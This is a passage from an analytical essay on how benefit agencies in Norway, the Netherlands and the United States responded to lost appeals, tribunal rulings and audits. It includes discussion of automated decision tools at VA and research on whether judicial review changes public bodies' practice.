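| May 2018 | A working group at the appeals office concludes that the regulation does not cover short visits | 11 |
| November 2018 | The tribunal proposes asking the EFTA Court, which interprets EEA law for Norway | 17 |
| December 2018 | The appeals office stops deciding these cases, and the directorate contacts the ministry | 18 |
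| March 2019 | The ministry tells the directorate to change its practice | 21 |
| June 2019 | NAV tells its staff to apply the new reading in future | 24 |
| October 2019 | The government tells the public | 28 |

NAV reported another 33 people to the police between August 2017 and the change of practice. A court convicted the last defendant on 17 September 2019, almost three months after NAV told its staff to stop applying the rule.

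NAV's managers told the inquiry that the tribunal's rulings had been inconsistent. By NAV's count, it had won at least five of these cases between June 2017 and July 2018. But the inquiry read them and found only one, from August 2017, that could support NAV's reading, and the members in that case had adopted NAV's argument without examining it. In most of the others, nobody had raised the regulation. In one, the members wrote that the regulation overrode the rule on staying in Norway, but upheld NAV's decision because the claimant had failed a different condition. Nearly all the members who considered the regulation understood it the same way, but an official who counted wins and losses without reading the reasons would have thought the tribunal was divided.

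NAV's other excuse is better. Most of the rulings only sent the case back, and staff took this to mean they had overlooked an argument rather than reached the wrong answer. That is a fair reading of the first ruling, in which the tribunal's members only expressed doubt. But it doesn't fit a ruling from late summer 2018, in which the tribunal held that the right to keep the allowance abroad followed directly from the regulation.

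People still disagree about how much NAV knew. The usual explanation is that its staff did not understand EEA law. Øyvind Stiansen, who has studied the scandal with Tommaso Pavone, told the University of Oslo that the tribunal's rulings had given NAV many chances to discover its mistake much earlier. *Hvem skal passe på rettsstaten?*, a Norwegian book, criticises the inquiry for portraying NAV as passive throughout. The settlement with the man in Spain supports the critics, because it means some officials had accepted years earlier that refusing benefits abroad could breach EEA law. But the inquiry received no document in which an employee warned that NAV was applying the rules wrongly, and the working group seems to have studied the question and made an honest mistake. Two of the inquiry's seven members dissented from parts of its account, including some of its views on the tribunal.

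### Why no higher court ruled

NAV could have challenged any of the nine rulings in the Court of Appeal. In 2018, its appeals office wanted to challenge the ruling on a woman who had made several trips to Spain while on the allowance. NAV was demanding about 200,000 kroner from her, and the facts were simple, which made it a good test case. The directorate decided against an appeal in early 2019, and by the end of January it had concluded that the tribunal was right.

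The tribunal could also have given a more authoritative ruling. Its head can add members to a panel when a ruling may determine how NAV decides other cases, and members regard themselves as bound by a ruling from a panel of five. The head, Trine Fernsjø, told the inquiry that she would normally consider this only after NAV had taken a position on the legal question and the tribunal disagreed with it. NAV said one reason it had not changed its practice was that the rulings came from two-member panels. It could have asked for a panel of five but never did. The inquiry blamed both NAV and the tribunal for this.

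The deadlock ended when one of the cases came back to the tribunal in autumn 2018 and NAV openly defended its reading. The tribunal then wrote that NAV did not seem to have taken account of its rulings, and said it was considering putting the question to the EFTA Court. An employee of the appeals office described this as "quite dramatic". Within a month, the prospect of an international court ruling on the circular had led the office to stop deciding such cases, which nine rulings from the tribunal had not done.

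But the EFTA Court never received the question. In February 2019 NAV told the tribunal that it would change its practice and asked for the case back, and the tribunal returned it along with two others. The claimants probably benefited, but people with older cases had no authoritative judgment to rely on, and NAV at first meant to apply the new reading only in future.

Remediation became urgent only in July 2019, when NAV's fraud investigators pointed out that if the new reading was right, courts might have convicted innocent people. NAV and the ministry then decided to reopen old decisions. After the scandal broke, the tribunal, Trygderetten, wrote that it expected NAV to reconsider cases in which the tribunal too had misread the regulation. By contrast, the Australian agencies that had unlawfully apportioned people's income said they could not reopen debts that a tribunal had already decided.

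The inquiry thought the tribunal had seen itself too much as a court that communicates only through its rulings. It recommended giving the tribunal a way to react when NAV does not follow them. Australia's tribunal president now has a duty of this kind. Norway has also made the rulings easier to find. Since December 2020, anyone has been able to read the tribunal's fully reasoned rulings free on a legal database, according to Trygderetten's annual report, *Årsrapport 2020*.

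### "All or nothing" in the Netherlands

Dutch childcare benefit covers part of what working parents pay for childcare. The tax authority's benefits office paid it in advance and checked afterwards. Parents had to pay the rest themselves and be able to prove they had paid the full cost for the year. The law did not specify what should happen if a parent could prove only part of it. The office decided that such a parent was entitled to no benefit for that year and had to repay everything.

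In 2019 the average family had childcare costs of €6,500, of which the benefit covered €4,700. If a parent with these costs could not prove that she paid the last €200, she would owe the full €4,700 under the office's reading. If the office instead reduced her benefit in proportion to the unproven costs, she would owe about €145. Because the office began systematic checks only after 2009, it could also demand several years' benefit at once, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros.

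Appeals went first to a district court and then to the judicial division of the Raad van State, or Council of State, whose rulings lower courts generally follow. The division accepted the "all or nothing" reading in 2011. *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), the Raad van State's review of its own role, explains that the early cases were mostly about parents who could prove little or nothing. In one, parents could account for only €1,600 of the €60,000 they had received. Losing everything seemed a reasonable result for them. But the division kept the same reading when it began to see cases with much smaller faults. One parent had to repay thousands of euros because she could not account for €190.

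Between 2008 and 2020 the court gave 1,591 rulings on childcare benefit, about 1,000 of them on decisions that a parent had no right to any benefit for a year. An official at the benefits office who had studied every ruling from before October 2019 would have concluded that the "all or nothing" reading was lawful. NAV did not act on its losses, but the Dutch office was winning on this point in the highest court, so no system for learning from lost appeals would have led it to change.

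### Why the court changed its mind so late

The judges had some good reasons for being strict. Parliament had deliberately left a hardship clause out of the law, and in 2014 it voted down a proposal to investigate and soften the repayment demands. The benefits office argued that if it reclaimed only the share a parent had failed to pay, parents would have no incentive to pay it. The judges also wanted everyone to face the same rule.

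The judges also lacked important information. The office's representatives assured them that parents could repay in 24 affordable monthly instalments, after which the office would not collect the rest, unless a parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. In practice, the office had to ignore some of a family's other debts when calculating what the family could afford. Disputes about collecting the money went to a different court, so these judges seldom saw what happened to parents afterwards.

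Bolhuis (2021), in *Mens of computer*, writes that most first-level judges saw little room to be less strict, even when they thought the result disproportionate, but that a small minority, mainly in Rotterdam and The Hague, did not follow the higher court's interpretation. The Rotterdam court set out its arguments in a letter. Judges from both levels discussed the letter in February 2014, but the higher court never answered it and did not change its interpretation.

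The court eased some of the harshest effects of its own reading of the law through settlements in individual cases. From 2015 its judges helped parents and the benefits office settle about 100 cases, roughly a tenth of those in which the office had cut the benefit to nothing. These parents got a better decision or a repayment plan. The court did not record the settlements or tell the lower courts about them, and its review concludes that the settlements kept it from a more structural solution.

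People withdrew 21.2% of first-level appeals before a judge heard them, which shocked Schuurmans (2021), a law professor who sat on the external committee that followed the review.

The court began by making small exceptions. In April 2019 it ruled on a family whose benefit for all of 2013 the office had refused over a difference of €115, according to the Dutch tax publisher Nextens. Then, on 23 October 2019, five days before the Norwegian government's announcement, the court gave up the "all or nothing" reading. One of the two rulings that day concerned parents who had received €15,937 in each of two years and could not account for €2,174 in the first and €8,016 in the second. Under the old reading, they would have had to repay about three times the missing amount.

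The court reached this result by interpreting the same provisions differently, so it could have reached it years earlier. In its review, the court accepts this and apologises to parents. Its tone had changed considerably since January 2021, when its president, van Ettekoven (2021), called it decidedly unusual for a parliamentary committee to criticise the highest administrative court on a point of law. He then led the review, and his role might have made it too gentle, but its main conclusion is that the court failed to give parents the legal protection they were entitled to expect.

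The binding rulings of October 2019 quickly changed the system. The finance minister changed the office's policy, Parliament added proportionality and a hardship clause to the law, and the court said that parents who had already lost could benefit too. In 2020 the court had only nine childcare benefit cases left to finish.

### The Palmen memo

The benefits office did lose one important case before then. In 2014, after an anti-fraud team had investigated a childminding agency in Eindhoven, the office abruptly stopped the benefits of more than 230 families who used it. Officials expected the parents to prove they were entitled to the money, but did not tell them what evidence to send. A parent won in the district court, and on 8 March 2017 the Council of State rejected the office's appeal.

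Sandra Palmen, who coordinated legal quality at the office, wrote a memo about the case two days later. She told the managers that the office had stopped the benefits on the wrong legal grounds and without proper care. She advised that it should uphold the parents' complaints and compensate them. She also wrote that she would have advised against the appeal. A manager had this sentence replaced with a milder one, according to PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het ‘memo-Palmen’* (2021), an investigation that the finance ministry commissioned from the accounting firm.

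The Dutch managers discussed the memo at an away day on 14 March, less than a week after the ruling, whereas NAV's appeals office took five months just to write to its directorate. The managers set up one group to improve the office's procedures and another to negotiate with a lawyer who represented some of the parents. The lawyer wanted a single sum for all her clients. The office insisted that each parent first hand over evidence, although its demands for evidence had caused many of the problems. The lawyer suspended the talks in June 2017, and another attempt failed after the National Ombudsman criticised the office that August.

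According to the Council of State's summary of PwC's findings, the tax authority ultimately did nothing with the memo. That is a little harsh, since the managers did negotiate, but the parents got no compensation from it. The office had every advantage that Human Services lacked in Robodebt, including a binding ruling and a senior lawyer who immediately explained what it meant for other people. The obstacle was remedying the harm already done. Checking each claim protects public money, but the families had been waiting since 2014, and the court had already faulted the way the office stopped their benefits.

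Even if the managers had followed all of Palmen's advice, they would have compensated only the families in the Eindhoven case. The ruling was about how the office had stopped their payments, and the court was still approving the "all or nothing" reading.

The memo then went unnoticed for two years. It had no date, author or addressee, and none of the managers sent it to the secretary who filed their papers. Auditors looking for documents on the case in 2018 missed it because they searched only file names. In June 2019 the junior finance minister, Menno Snel, asked whether anyone had raised doubts earlier, and Palmen sent the memo to a colleague. Staff mentioned it in a draft fact sheet but replaced that sheet a few days later with one on another subject. PwC could not establish why, and found no sign that Snel had received the memo itself.

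In August 2020 Palmen sent the memo to the official who was collecting documents for a parliamentary inquiry. The official did not pass it on, because the inquiry had asked only for papers that had reached the top of the tax authority. The inquiry was therefore less likely to see warnings that managers had kept to themselves. Members of parliament eventually noticed the reference in the old fact sheet and asked for the memo by name. Nextens reported that the government released a redacted version in October 2020, after pressure from the MP Pieter Omtzigt. The government released the full text in December.

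### Why appeals could not expose the risk model

In June 2019, a team leader who had reviewed the original file the month before reported why the office had investigated these families, which the lost appeal of 2017 had not revealed. The anti-fraud team had started from health inspection reports that supposedly pointed to fraud, but its records were too scattered and incomplete to justify what the office later did to the parents. Palmen's memo had not questioned the investigation itself, and neither the parents nor the judges had been in a good position to do so.

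The office also used a statistical model that gave benefit applications a risk score, and staff checked those with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model used Dutch citizenship as an indicator, and considered this discriminatory. Parents did not know that a model had selected them, so they could not complain about it. They received a request for documents and then a decision about their benefit, and appealed against the decision.

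A court would then ask whether the parent had proved her costs, a question unrelated to why the office checked her. The invented numbers below are for a case where small faults are equally common in two groups, and the model selects people at random within each group but picks far more from group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Parents receiving the benefit | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Parents with a small fault in their records | 1,000 | 1,000 |
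| Parents the model selects for a check | 2,000 | 200 |
| Parents who lose their benefit | 200 | 20 |

All 220 parents who lost their benefit had a fault in their records. A court that accepted the "all or nothing" reading would uphold every decision, and the overturn rate would be zero. Yet parents in group A were ten times as likely to lose their benefit. To discover this, someone has to compare the people the model selected with those it did not select, who have no decision to appeal.

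If the agency had told parents that a model had selected them, their lawyers could have asked for the selection figures. The parents might still have lost, because a judge could rule that a parent who cannot prove her costs owes the money whatever the reason for the check. An auditor or regulator who can examine the whole model is better placed to find this kind of fault than a tribunal that sees one family at a time.

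Parents also need their files to find out why the office treated them as it did, and years later they still had trouble getting them. In September 2025 the benefits office warned in an internal memo that parents were not receiving all the relevant documents. According to de Kruif, in *Memo over niet-verstrekken toeslagenstukken bereikte staatssecretaris Palmen niet*, the ministry said the memo had never reached Sandra Palmen, by then the junior minister responsible for putting things right.

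## US disability benefits: coding the reasons for reversed decisions

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) tried more deliberately than any agency described so far to learn from its reversed decisions. In 2008, staff at its Appeals Council began answering a fixed set of questions about each disability case they reviewed, so that analysts could count the errors and trace them to particular judges or policies. Yet in the 1980s, SSA had openly declined to apply appeal court rulings to anyone except the people who had won them.

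The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays benefits to people who are too ill or disabled to work. A state agency makes the first decision and normally reconsiders it if the claimant objects. The claimant can then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for SSA. If the judge denies the claim, the claimant can ask the Appeals Council to review the decision, and after that can sue in a federal district court. The Council and the courts often remand a case, or send it back for a new decision.

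### Obeying a court for one claimant at a time

Ray and Lubbers (2015) write in *A Government Success Story* that SSA based its non-acquiescence on a law requiring it to run a uniform national programme. American appeal courts mostly cover separate regions, called circuits, and a ruling binds only the courts in its own circuit. If the courts for Florida and New York read the law differently, SSA could not follow both without treating people with the same illness differently. Keeping to its own reading also let SSA wait for the Supreme Court to settle the disagreement.

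But the policy did not treat people uniformly either. A claimant in Florida who reached the appeal court would win, while SSA would refuse her neighbour using the interpretation of the law that the court had just rejected. Many disability claimants are too ill or too poor to sue. The courts eventually certified several large class actions, so SSA could no longer limit the effect of a defeat to one person and had to decide many claims again.

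SSA later promised in a regulation to apply a circuit court's ruling even if it disagreed, unless it planned to seek further review or relitigate the question. It tells its staff how to do so in notices called acquiescence rulings. One of these concerns *Bloodsworth v Heckler*, a 1983 decision that let claimants in Alabama, Florida and Georgia sue after the Appeals Council had dismissed their request for review. Claimants elsewhere generally had no such right. SSA issued the acquiescence ruling in 1999, 16 years later.

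SSA thus gave up some national uniformity to follow the courts. Its regulation resembles the position Australia's Administrative Review Council took in 2026.

Courts had been remanding cases because SSA's judges did not explain their decisions, for example how much weight they gave to a doctor's opinion. In 1996 SSA accepted the courts' position and issued eight rulings on what its judges had to explain. The courts kept remanding cases at a high rate, now because the judges had not followed the new instructions.

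### From remand orders to data

Members of the Appeals Council saw the same mistakes year after year. Each remand order went to one judge and covered one case, and the most common reasons for remands hardly changed. SSA also checked small random samples of decisions, but the resulting reports had little effect. Without figures, Council members could not persuade anyone to change a policy.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, had told SSA in 1987 that the Council should concentrate on improving the whole system. It also suggested considering abolishing the Council if reform brought no improvement. SSA did not act on this immediately. From 1995, it lent some of the Council's analysts to hearing offices for two years to help clear a backlog.

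Electronic case files made the work practical. Council members mapped SSA's policies as a decision tree with about 2,000 possible outcomes. The tree lists the questions a judge must consider, in order, but leaves matters of judgment to the judge. In March 2008, the Council introduced the Appeals Case Analysis Tool, a set of electronic forms that grew to more than 500 questions. A lawyer or paralegal reviewing a case answers only the questions that apply to it. From March 2009, staff also recorded why the courts had remanded cases.

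Answers to fixed questions are much easier to count than the summary reasons that British tribunal judges wrote in their own words. By 2012 the Council had identified 170 types of error.

Analysts could then see who was making each error. If one judge kept making a mistake that colleagues avoided, the Council could offer that judge training. If nearly all judges had trouble with the same policy, the policy was probably unclear. Analysts found such policies with heat maps, which are tables that use colour to show where errors are concentrated.

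Judges can see their own results in a program called "How MI Doing?", which compares their work with that of their peers. The Council began adding training modules on specific errors, each with a short desk guide and links to the relevant regulations. Ray told the IBM Center for The Business of Government that without feedback, people who follow the same process start to diverge.

Judges had some reason to be wary of comparisons. In the early 1980s, SSA reviewed more decisions by judges who granted an unusually high share of claims. A judges' association sued, arguing that this interfered with judges' independence. By then SSA had already stopped selecting judges this way, and it agreed to a regulation against choosing cases for correction by the name of the judge or office. SSA may still study one judge's work in a "focused review" of 60 or more cases. This can improve later decisions, but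 SSA leaves the reviewed decisions alone, even if they were wrong, unless it suspects something like fraud.

From late 2010 the Council also sampled about 3,700 to 7,100 unappealed decisions a year. These were mostly awards, so they did not show how many people give up after a wrong refusal. In 2015 the Council still hoped to start sampling unappealed refusals.

The data also influenced policy. SSA asked ACUS to study several disputed rules, and Ray and Lubbers write that many of the issues came from the Council's analysis. After one of these studies, SSA proposed in 2014 to require claimants to submit all the evidence they had obtained, with some exceptions. But Ray and Lubbers give much more detail about training than about rules, so it is hard to tell how often a pattern of remands led SSA to change a policy.

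### Did the decisions improve?

Gerald Ray was a senior member of the Appeals Council who had helped build the decision tree and the analysis tool, and had received a presidential award for this work. His co-author, the law professor Jeffrey Lubbers, advised ACUS, whose recommendations the article credits. They call the project a success in their title, but also publish figures readers can use to test that claim.

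| US financial year | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of judges' unfavourable decisions that claimants took to the Council | 39% | 45% | 39% | 38% | 37% |
| Share of the Council's cases in which it granted review | 25% | 24% | 21% | 19% | 16% |
| Court remands as a share of new court cases | 50% | 44% | 40% | 37% | 47% |

The Council granted review about a third less often in 2014 than in 2010. This could mean that judges made fewer mistakes or that the Council caught fewer of them. Its staff finished about 146 requests per employee in 2013, up from 100 in 2011. Ray and Lubbers count this as a gain in productivity, but faster reviewers may also miss more mistakes.

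The courts provide a better check because they do not answer to SSA. Their remands fell along with the Council's until 2013, which supports the article's argument, but rose almost to the 2010 level in 2014. The article's claim that court remands declined is therefore barely true over the full five years. The 2014 figure may exaggerate the rise, since courts often remand a case some time after the claimant files it, and a given year's remands and new cases therefore involve partly different people.

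The timing also casts doubt on the idea that feedback to judges caused the improvement. In 2012 SSA's inspector general found that the agency had not told most judges the results of quality reviews of their decisions. The Council launched its training modules on remand reasons for the hearing offices in August 2014, less than two months before the financial year ended, so they cannot explain a fall that began in 2011.

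The inspector general's other results are more favourable. A 2014 report on judges who both decided and granted unusually many claims found that the share of decisions with quality problems had fallen from 66% in 2010 to 28% in 2013. But SSA had also limited some judges' caseloads, and judges with more time per case may well make fewer mistakes. The decisions probably improved, but these figures cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of lighter caseloads and closer monitoring.

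By 2015 the Council had also started using software that analyses ordinary language. Data scientists used the Council's categories of error to write programs that search decided cases for signs of particular mistakes. Council staff review each case the software picks out before taking any corrective action. The software could help claimants who never appealed, but the Council has only 60 days after a decision to start a review on its own initiative. If software or a colleague catches a mistake in a draft, the claimant never receives the wrong decision.

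### Checking veterans' decisions in draft

The Board of Veterans' Appeals tried using lawyers instead of software to check its draft decisions. The Board hears appeals against the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which pays benefits to former members of the armed forces and their families. A team of full-time lawyers reviewed a random 5% to 10% of the drafts. If they found a legal error, they wrote a memo to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

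Because the team reviewed drafts chosen at random, those drafts should have been no better or worse on average than the rest before review. If the review worked, veterans should then have appealed against fewer of them, and the court should have reversed fewer. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used data on nearly 600,000 cases up to 2016 and found no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. The estimates were precise, so a large effect is unlikely.

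Ho and colleagues argue from the Board's internal records that this was because the team had two conflicting jobs. It was supposed both to measure the Board's accuracy and to reduce remands, but every error it recorded made the Board look less accurate. The numbers below are invented. They assume that 200 of 1,000 drafts contain an error that would lead a court to reverse the decision, and that judges correct every error the team records.

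| What the team counts as an error | Errors recorded | Accuracy score | Faulty decisions that the Board issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything a court would reverse | 200 | 80% | 0 |
| Only the most obvious mistakes | 50 | 95% | 150 |

The Board scores better under the definition that helps fewer veterans, so a manager who reads only the score will think the checks are working well.

David Ames, a co-author of the study, was formerly chief of VA's Office of Quality Review, according to Stanford Law School's *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System*. He therefore knew the work first-hand, as Ray did at SSA. But Ames had less to gain from his conclusion, since he was reporting that this kind of review had not worked. The study also had a proper comparison group, which the SSA figures lack, so it is the stronger evidence.

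VA also checks the staff who make the first decisions. The War Horse, a newsroom that covers the military, reports that a specialist reviews three to five randomly chosen claims from each employee every month, and that a colleague audits some of those reviews. Derek Debus, a lawyer who represents veterans, compared this to police officers investigating themselves. He would judge accuracy by how many appeals VA grants or returns for another review. Appeals would be a more independent but slower test, and they miss everyone who gives up. VA could use both methods, and a large gap between their results would suggest that its own reviewers were too lenient.

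### Automatic grants to survivors

VA has automated some decisions completely. When a veteran dies because of an illness or injury connected to military service, the surviving spouse, children or parents may receive a monthly payment. A program reads the death certificate and the application. If the claim meets all of a set of fixed rules, the program grants it and writes the letter. It passes all other claims to an employee.

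The VA inspector general's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined 160 of about 8,100 automatic grants from the year to August 2024. Most of the families were entitled to the money, but none of the 160 decisions listed the evidence properly, and most named only the death certificate. At least 2% of the grants led to wrong payments, worth at least $2.7 million in total. Some went to people whose relative had died of an unrelated condition, while other people received too little.

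Appeals were unlikely to expose most of these faults. A widow who has won a monthly payment has little reason to complain that the letter omits her marriage certificate, and someone VA has paid by mistake has even less reason to complain. People who were paid too little might appeal, but only if they realised it.

An employee had reported the missing evidence in the system for tracking software defects in April 2020, while VA was introducing the program. The office in charge decided that the letter and the decision together listed enough evidence, and VA closed the defect report the same month. The inspectors found similar faults in decisions from September and October 2025.

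VA's quality-review checklist for automatic decisions covered whether the program had worked as designed and reached the right result, but not whether its letters met the legal requirements. Two other kinds of quality review led to no proposals for improving the automation during the period the inspectors examined.

VA replied that its automatic decisions complied with all legal requirements. It also argued that it designs checklists for employees to find variation between people, which does not arise when a program decides. This is a good reason to check fewer automatic decisions, but not to check them less thoroughly, because a careful reading of one letter could have revealed a fault in thousands.

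After hearing the preliminary findings in March 2025, VA removed one cause of the errors by changing the rule instead of the program. Its manual had required a long explanation of each decision, but the program did not write one, and VA dropped that requirement for survivors' claims. The inspectors agreed that a short explanation is often enough, but pointed out that the program cannot detect when a case needs a longer one.

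VA promised to correct the other faults by 31 October 2026, after moving to a new platform. VA OIG accepted the revised quality checklist in July 2026, but its recommendation to fix the automation itself was still open in late August.

### The tool that summarises veterans' evidence

For veterans' own disability claims, VA uses a program called Automated Decision Support. It searches military and medical records for relevant evidence and summarizes it for the employee who decides the claim. By May 2026 it covered more than 170 of VA's diagnostic codes.

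A mistake by this tool can easily look like a mistake by the employee. If the summary omits a hospital record and the employee denies the claim, a judge on appeal may find that the employee overlooked evidence. The ruling might not mention the software, and the people who maintain it may never hear of the case.

Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar*, reported in November that VA employees said the tool's mistakes could delay benefits or lead to wrong refusals. In July, Congresswoman Nikki Budzinski had passed on similar complaints from employees, according to Robles (2026), in *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*. Jason Anderson, who decided claims until May 2025, told The War Horse that the tool sped up his work but was "really hit or miss", and that he often had to find what it had overlooked. People who use the tool every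 day can reliably report that it makes mistakes, but their accounts cannot establish how often it does so nationwide.

Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026) reports that VA's own accuracy figure was over 94% at the end of March, which an official, Margarita Devlin, called the highest in two years. That figure counts each medical issue separately. VA got 83% of whole claims right. The two figures are compatible, because a claim with three issues, each with an independent 94% chance of being right, has an 83% chance of being entirely right. But both figures cover all claims, so they don't measure whether the tool makes decisions better or worse.

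VA's main reply to its critics is that people remain in charge. Devlin told Congress in April that the tool "does not make any decisions and will not deny a claim". In July, FedScoop reports, another official told a hearing that a trained employee decides every disability claim. The automatic grants to survivors are a different benefit, so they do not contradict this. But an employee who trusts an incomplete summary can still refuse a claim because of it. Officials say that staff can look for missing information themselves, but staff must first notice that something is missing. Michigan also had investigators review MiDAS's accusations, and they let through many false ones.

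VA has made system-level corrections to the tool, but an audit prompted them and the process took more than two years. *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023), a report by VA's inspector general, examined a pilot for high blood pressure claims. The inspectors found errors in 27% of the claims they reviewed, according to *VA's Automated Benefits System Made Errors* (2023). VA objected that the tool was at a very early stage and had handled less than 8% of such claims. It later told The War Horse that it had made "multiple enhancements" in response, and the inspector general accepted its progress in December 2025.

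Devlin said VA updates the tool every six to eight weeks, so the agency can evidently change the software quickly once it decides what to change. Appeals or routine quality reviews may have prompted some of these updates, but VA credited only the inspector general's findings when it told The War Horse about its improvements.

VA has many disputed decisions to learn from. Veterans who disagree with a decision can file a supplemental claim, usually with new evidence, and ask first-level staff to decide again. *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, by the law firm CCK Law, counts 685,669 of these claims in 2025, up from 50,102 in 2019, with about half bringing the veteran at least some relief. Much of the growth is because the present system began only in 2019 and a 2022 law made many more veterans eligible. Katz (2026) reports in *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious'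 Mistakes* that the number of pending higher-level reviews, in which a senior employee looks at a claim again, has doubled since January 2025. Devlin says that veterans still appeal about 11% of decisions, and that the total has risen because VA decides more claims.

These cases would be far more useful if VA staff answered a few fixed questions, like the Appeals Council's, whenever VA changed a decision. Staff could record whether the tool had summarised the file, whether the decisive document was already in the file, and whether the summary had left it out. VA could then compare claims for the same condition with and without the tool. It would also learn which successful claims depended on new evidence and which on evidence it already held.

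VA may have closed some appeals before anyone could learn from them. U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs* reports that VA is preparing to settle a class action alleging that a computer error led it to close thousands of appeals by mistake. The appeals were in the system VA used to track appeals before 2019, and some of the veterans and relatives who filed them said they never heard back.

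## How often lost cases change an agency, and what that says about democratic responsiveness

Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS became famous because they went so badly wrong, while an agency that rewrites its guidance after a ruling rarely makes the news, so the famous cases can't show how often losing leads an agency to correct its rules. Several researchers have studied what more ordinary public bodies do after losing, mostly in judicial review and mostly before those bodies relied much on software. Their results differ widely. *Administrative justice and the control of bureaucratic decision-making* (Gill, 2016), a doctoral thesis that reviews this research, quotes the legal scholar Jeff King's verdict that judicial review has "some impact, occasionally too much, more often too little".

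### What public bodies changed after losing in court

Creyke and McMillan (2004), in *Judicial review outcomes*, looked at what happened after Australian federal agencies lost judicial reviews. According to Gill, they found that judicial review significantly affected agencies' policies and practices.

This is encouraging, and it fits the end of Robodebt, when the government gave way to a court case after years of disregarding tribunals. But in 2004 an agency could change a policy mostly by changing the guidance its officials read. It may now have to change its software too, and in the case of the cancelled job-seeker payments, this still hadn't happened two years after Parliament amended the Act.

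Platt, Sunkin and Calvo (2009), in *Judicial Review Litigation as an Incentive to Change*, compared legal challenges with official performance ratings, from zero to four stars, for 149 English councils from 2002 to 2005. Councils faced five challenges a year on average, though one faced 103 in 2002. Those with more challenges tended to have lower ratings. But among councils with the same number of challenges in a given year, those that had seen an increase from the previous year had slightly higher ratings. The researchers cautiously suggest that a sudden increase shocks a council into improving.

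The table applies the study's estimates to three imaginary councils. It gives the effects in points on the study's underlying performance scale, where one star covers roughly two to three points.

| Challenges last year | Challenges this year | Effect of this year's number | Effect of the increase | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | −0.51 | 0 | −0.51 |
| 5 | 10 | −0.51 | +0.16 | −0.35 |
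| 5 | 5 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

The study finds that the council whose challenges rose from 5 to 10 does better than the one that had 10 in both years. But the first council does worse than the one that stayed at 5, so the result could simply mean that councils with fewer past challenges are better run, even if none of them learned from the challenges. Platt and colleagues warn that something else may have caused both the extra challenges and the better ratings. The ratings also covered a council's work as a whole, so they can't show whether it changed the particular rule that a court had rejected.

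The project's 42 interviews, mostly with council officers, are more helpful on that point. In 2003 a court ruled that the London borough of Hillingdon had misunderstood its duties to young people who had arrived as unaccompanied child asylum seekers. Councils had to keep supporting them until they were 21, or longer if they stayed in full-time education, but central government did not give councils what they considered enough money. Many councils then recorded these young people under the correct section of the law without giving them much more help. An agency could similarly change the legal basis that a program prints on its letters without changing the calculation.

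A 2005 ruling against Caerphilly, in Wales, had a better result. The judge criticised the council's treatment of a teenager who had left a young offender institution, and spelled out what councils must do in such cases. Welsh councils held a conference in 2006 on how to comply. Officials thought the judge harsh and took a long time to find the ruling useful, but they eventually credited it with better care plans. A ruling with such exact instructions is also easier to turn into code.

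### Officials who lost repeatedly

Simon Halliday studied the homelessness units of three English councils that people often took to court. *Institutional Racism in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (2000), one publication from this research, describes the work as ethnographic, meaning it relied on close study of officials at work. According to Gill, Halliday found that the councils still made many unlawful decisions, and that when their experience in court did affect them, they often used what they had learned to protect their decisions from challenge.

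Halliday concluded that court rulings influence officials only if the rulings are clear and consistent, and officials know about them, want to follow them and can apply them. The courts' idea of a fair decision must also outweigh other pressures, such as a housing shortage.

Software can make it easier to apply a ruling, because once programmers have coded the rule correctly, it no longer matters whether hundreds of officers have read the ruling or agree with it. But the few people who specify the software must still know about the ruling and want to follow it. Software could also help an agency defend weak decisions, since one carefully worded template can make thousands of them look well reasoned. Halliday deliberately chose councils that faced a lot of litigation, so his study shows that repeated losses may not be enough to change how an agency decides cases, but it doesn't show how common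 this is.

Research on tribunals is scarcer. Gill cites a 1999 study by Evans of the tribunal that hears appeals about children with special educational needs. Of the officials who responded, 85% said the tribunal had led to no major policy changes, but 41% said they had changed their procedures because parents might appeal. An appeal system can therefore influence decisions that nobody appeals, and a researcher who looked only at what happened after each ruling would miss this.

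The courts' influence may also fade. Over ten years, Sunkin and Pick followed the body that reviewed decisions on the Social Fund, a British scheme of grants and loans for people on low incomes. The courts influenced the body strongly when it was new, but less as managerial aims began to compete with legal ones.

Gill interviewed 44 staff who made decisions about school admissions, school transport and special educational needs at six English county councils. All six were among the quarter of councils that faced the most appeals and complaints.

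| Who found against the council | What staff said they changed | What limited the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Local Government Ombudsman | Procedures, guidance, letters and training | Staff often thought the criticism was about side issues |
| Special educational needs tribunal | Mainly how they defended or conceded appeals | The tribunal decided each case afresh and did not publish its decisions |
| Courts | Standard wording and legal advice, while older rulings had entered the national admissions codes | Few cases reached a judgment |

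The councils generally complied with rulings in their own cases. They learned much less from rulings against other councils, which they usually heard about through professional networks. A senior judge told Gill that she had no idea what councils did after her rulings.

One binding ruling concerned how much extra a council must pay for transport when parents prefer a more distant school. A lawyer at one council advised that amending its policy would be safest, but the council kept the policy and waited to see how later appeals went. Other councils also preferred to deal with the cost case by case. One council lawyer described settling individual legal challenges as "damage limitation", because hundreds of other people might otherwise come forward.

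School transport is closer to an automated benefit than most of what Gill studied, because a policy on distance and cost is easier to code than a judgment about a child's needs. But the councils hesitated because of the expense, and software that was quick to change would not have made the transport cheaper.

Gill notes that the few quantitative studies have found much more influence from courts than the qualitative ones. This may be partly because researchers like Halliday and Gill chose public bodies that were often in trouble. Courts are also only one influence on public bodies. In a later study of road maintenance in Scotland, Halliday found that councils had become much more law-abiding, largely because of professional networks and pressure from the insurance system.

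### Appeals as a fire alarm

Appeals may also matter to elected politicians, who make rules for millions of people and seldom see the results. For example, ministers may not have known about the Universal Credit payday problem when they approved the design, and someone who appeals can supply that information.

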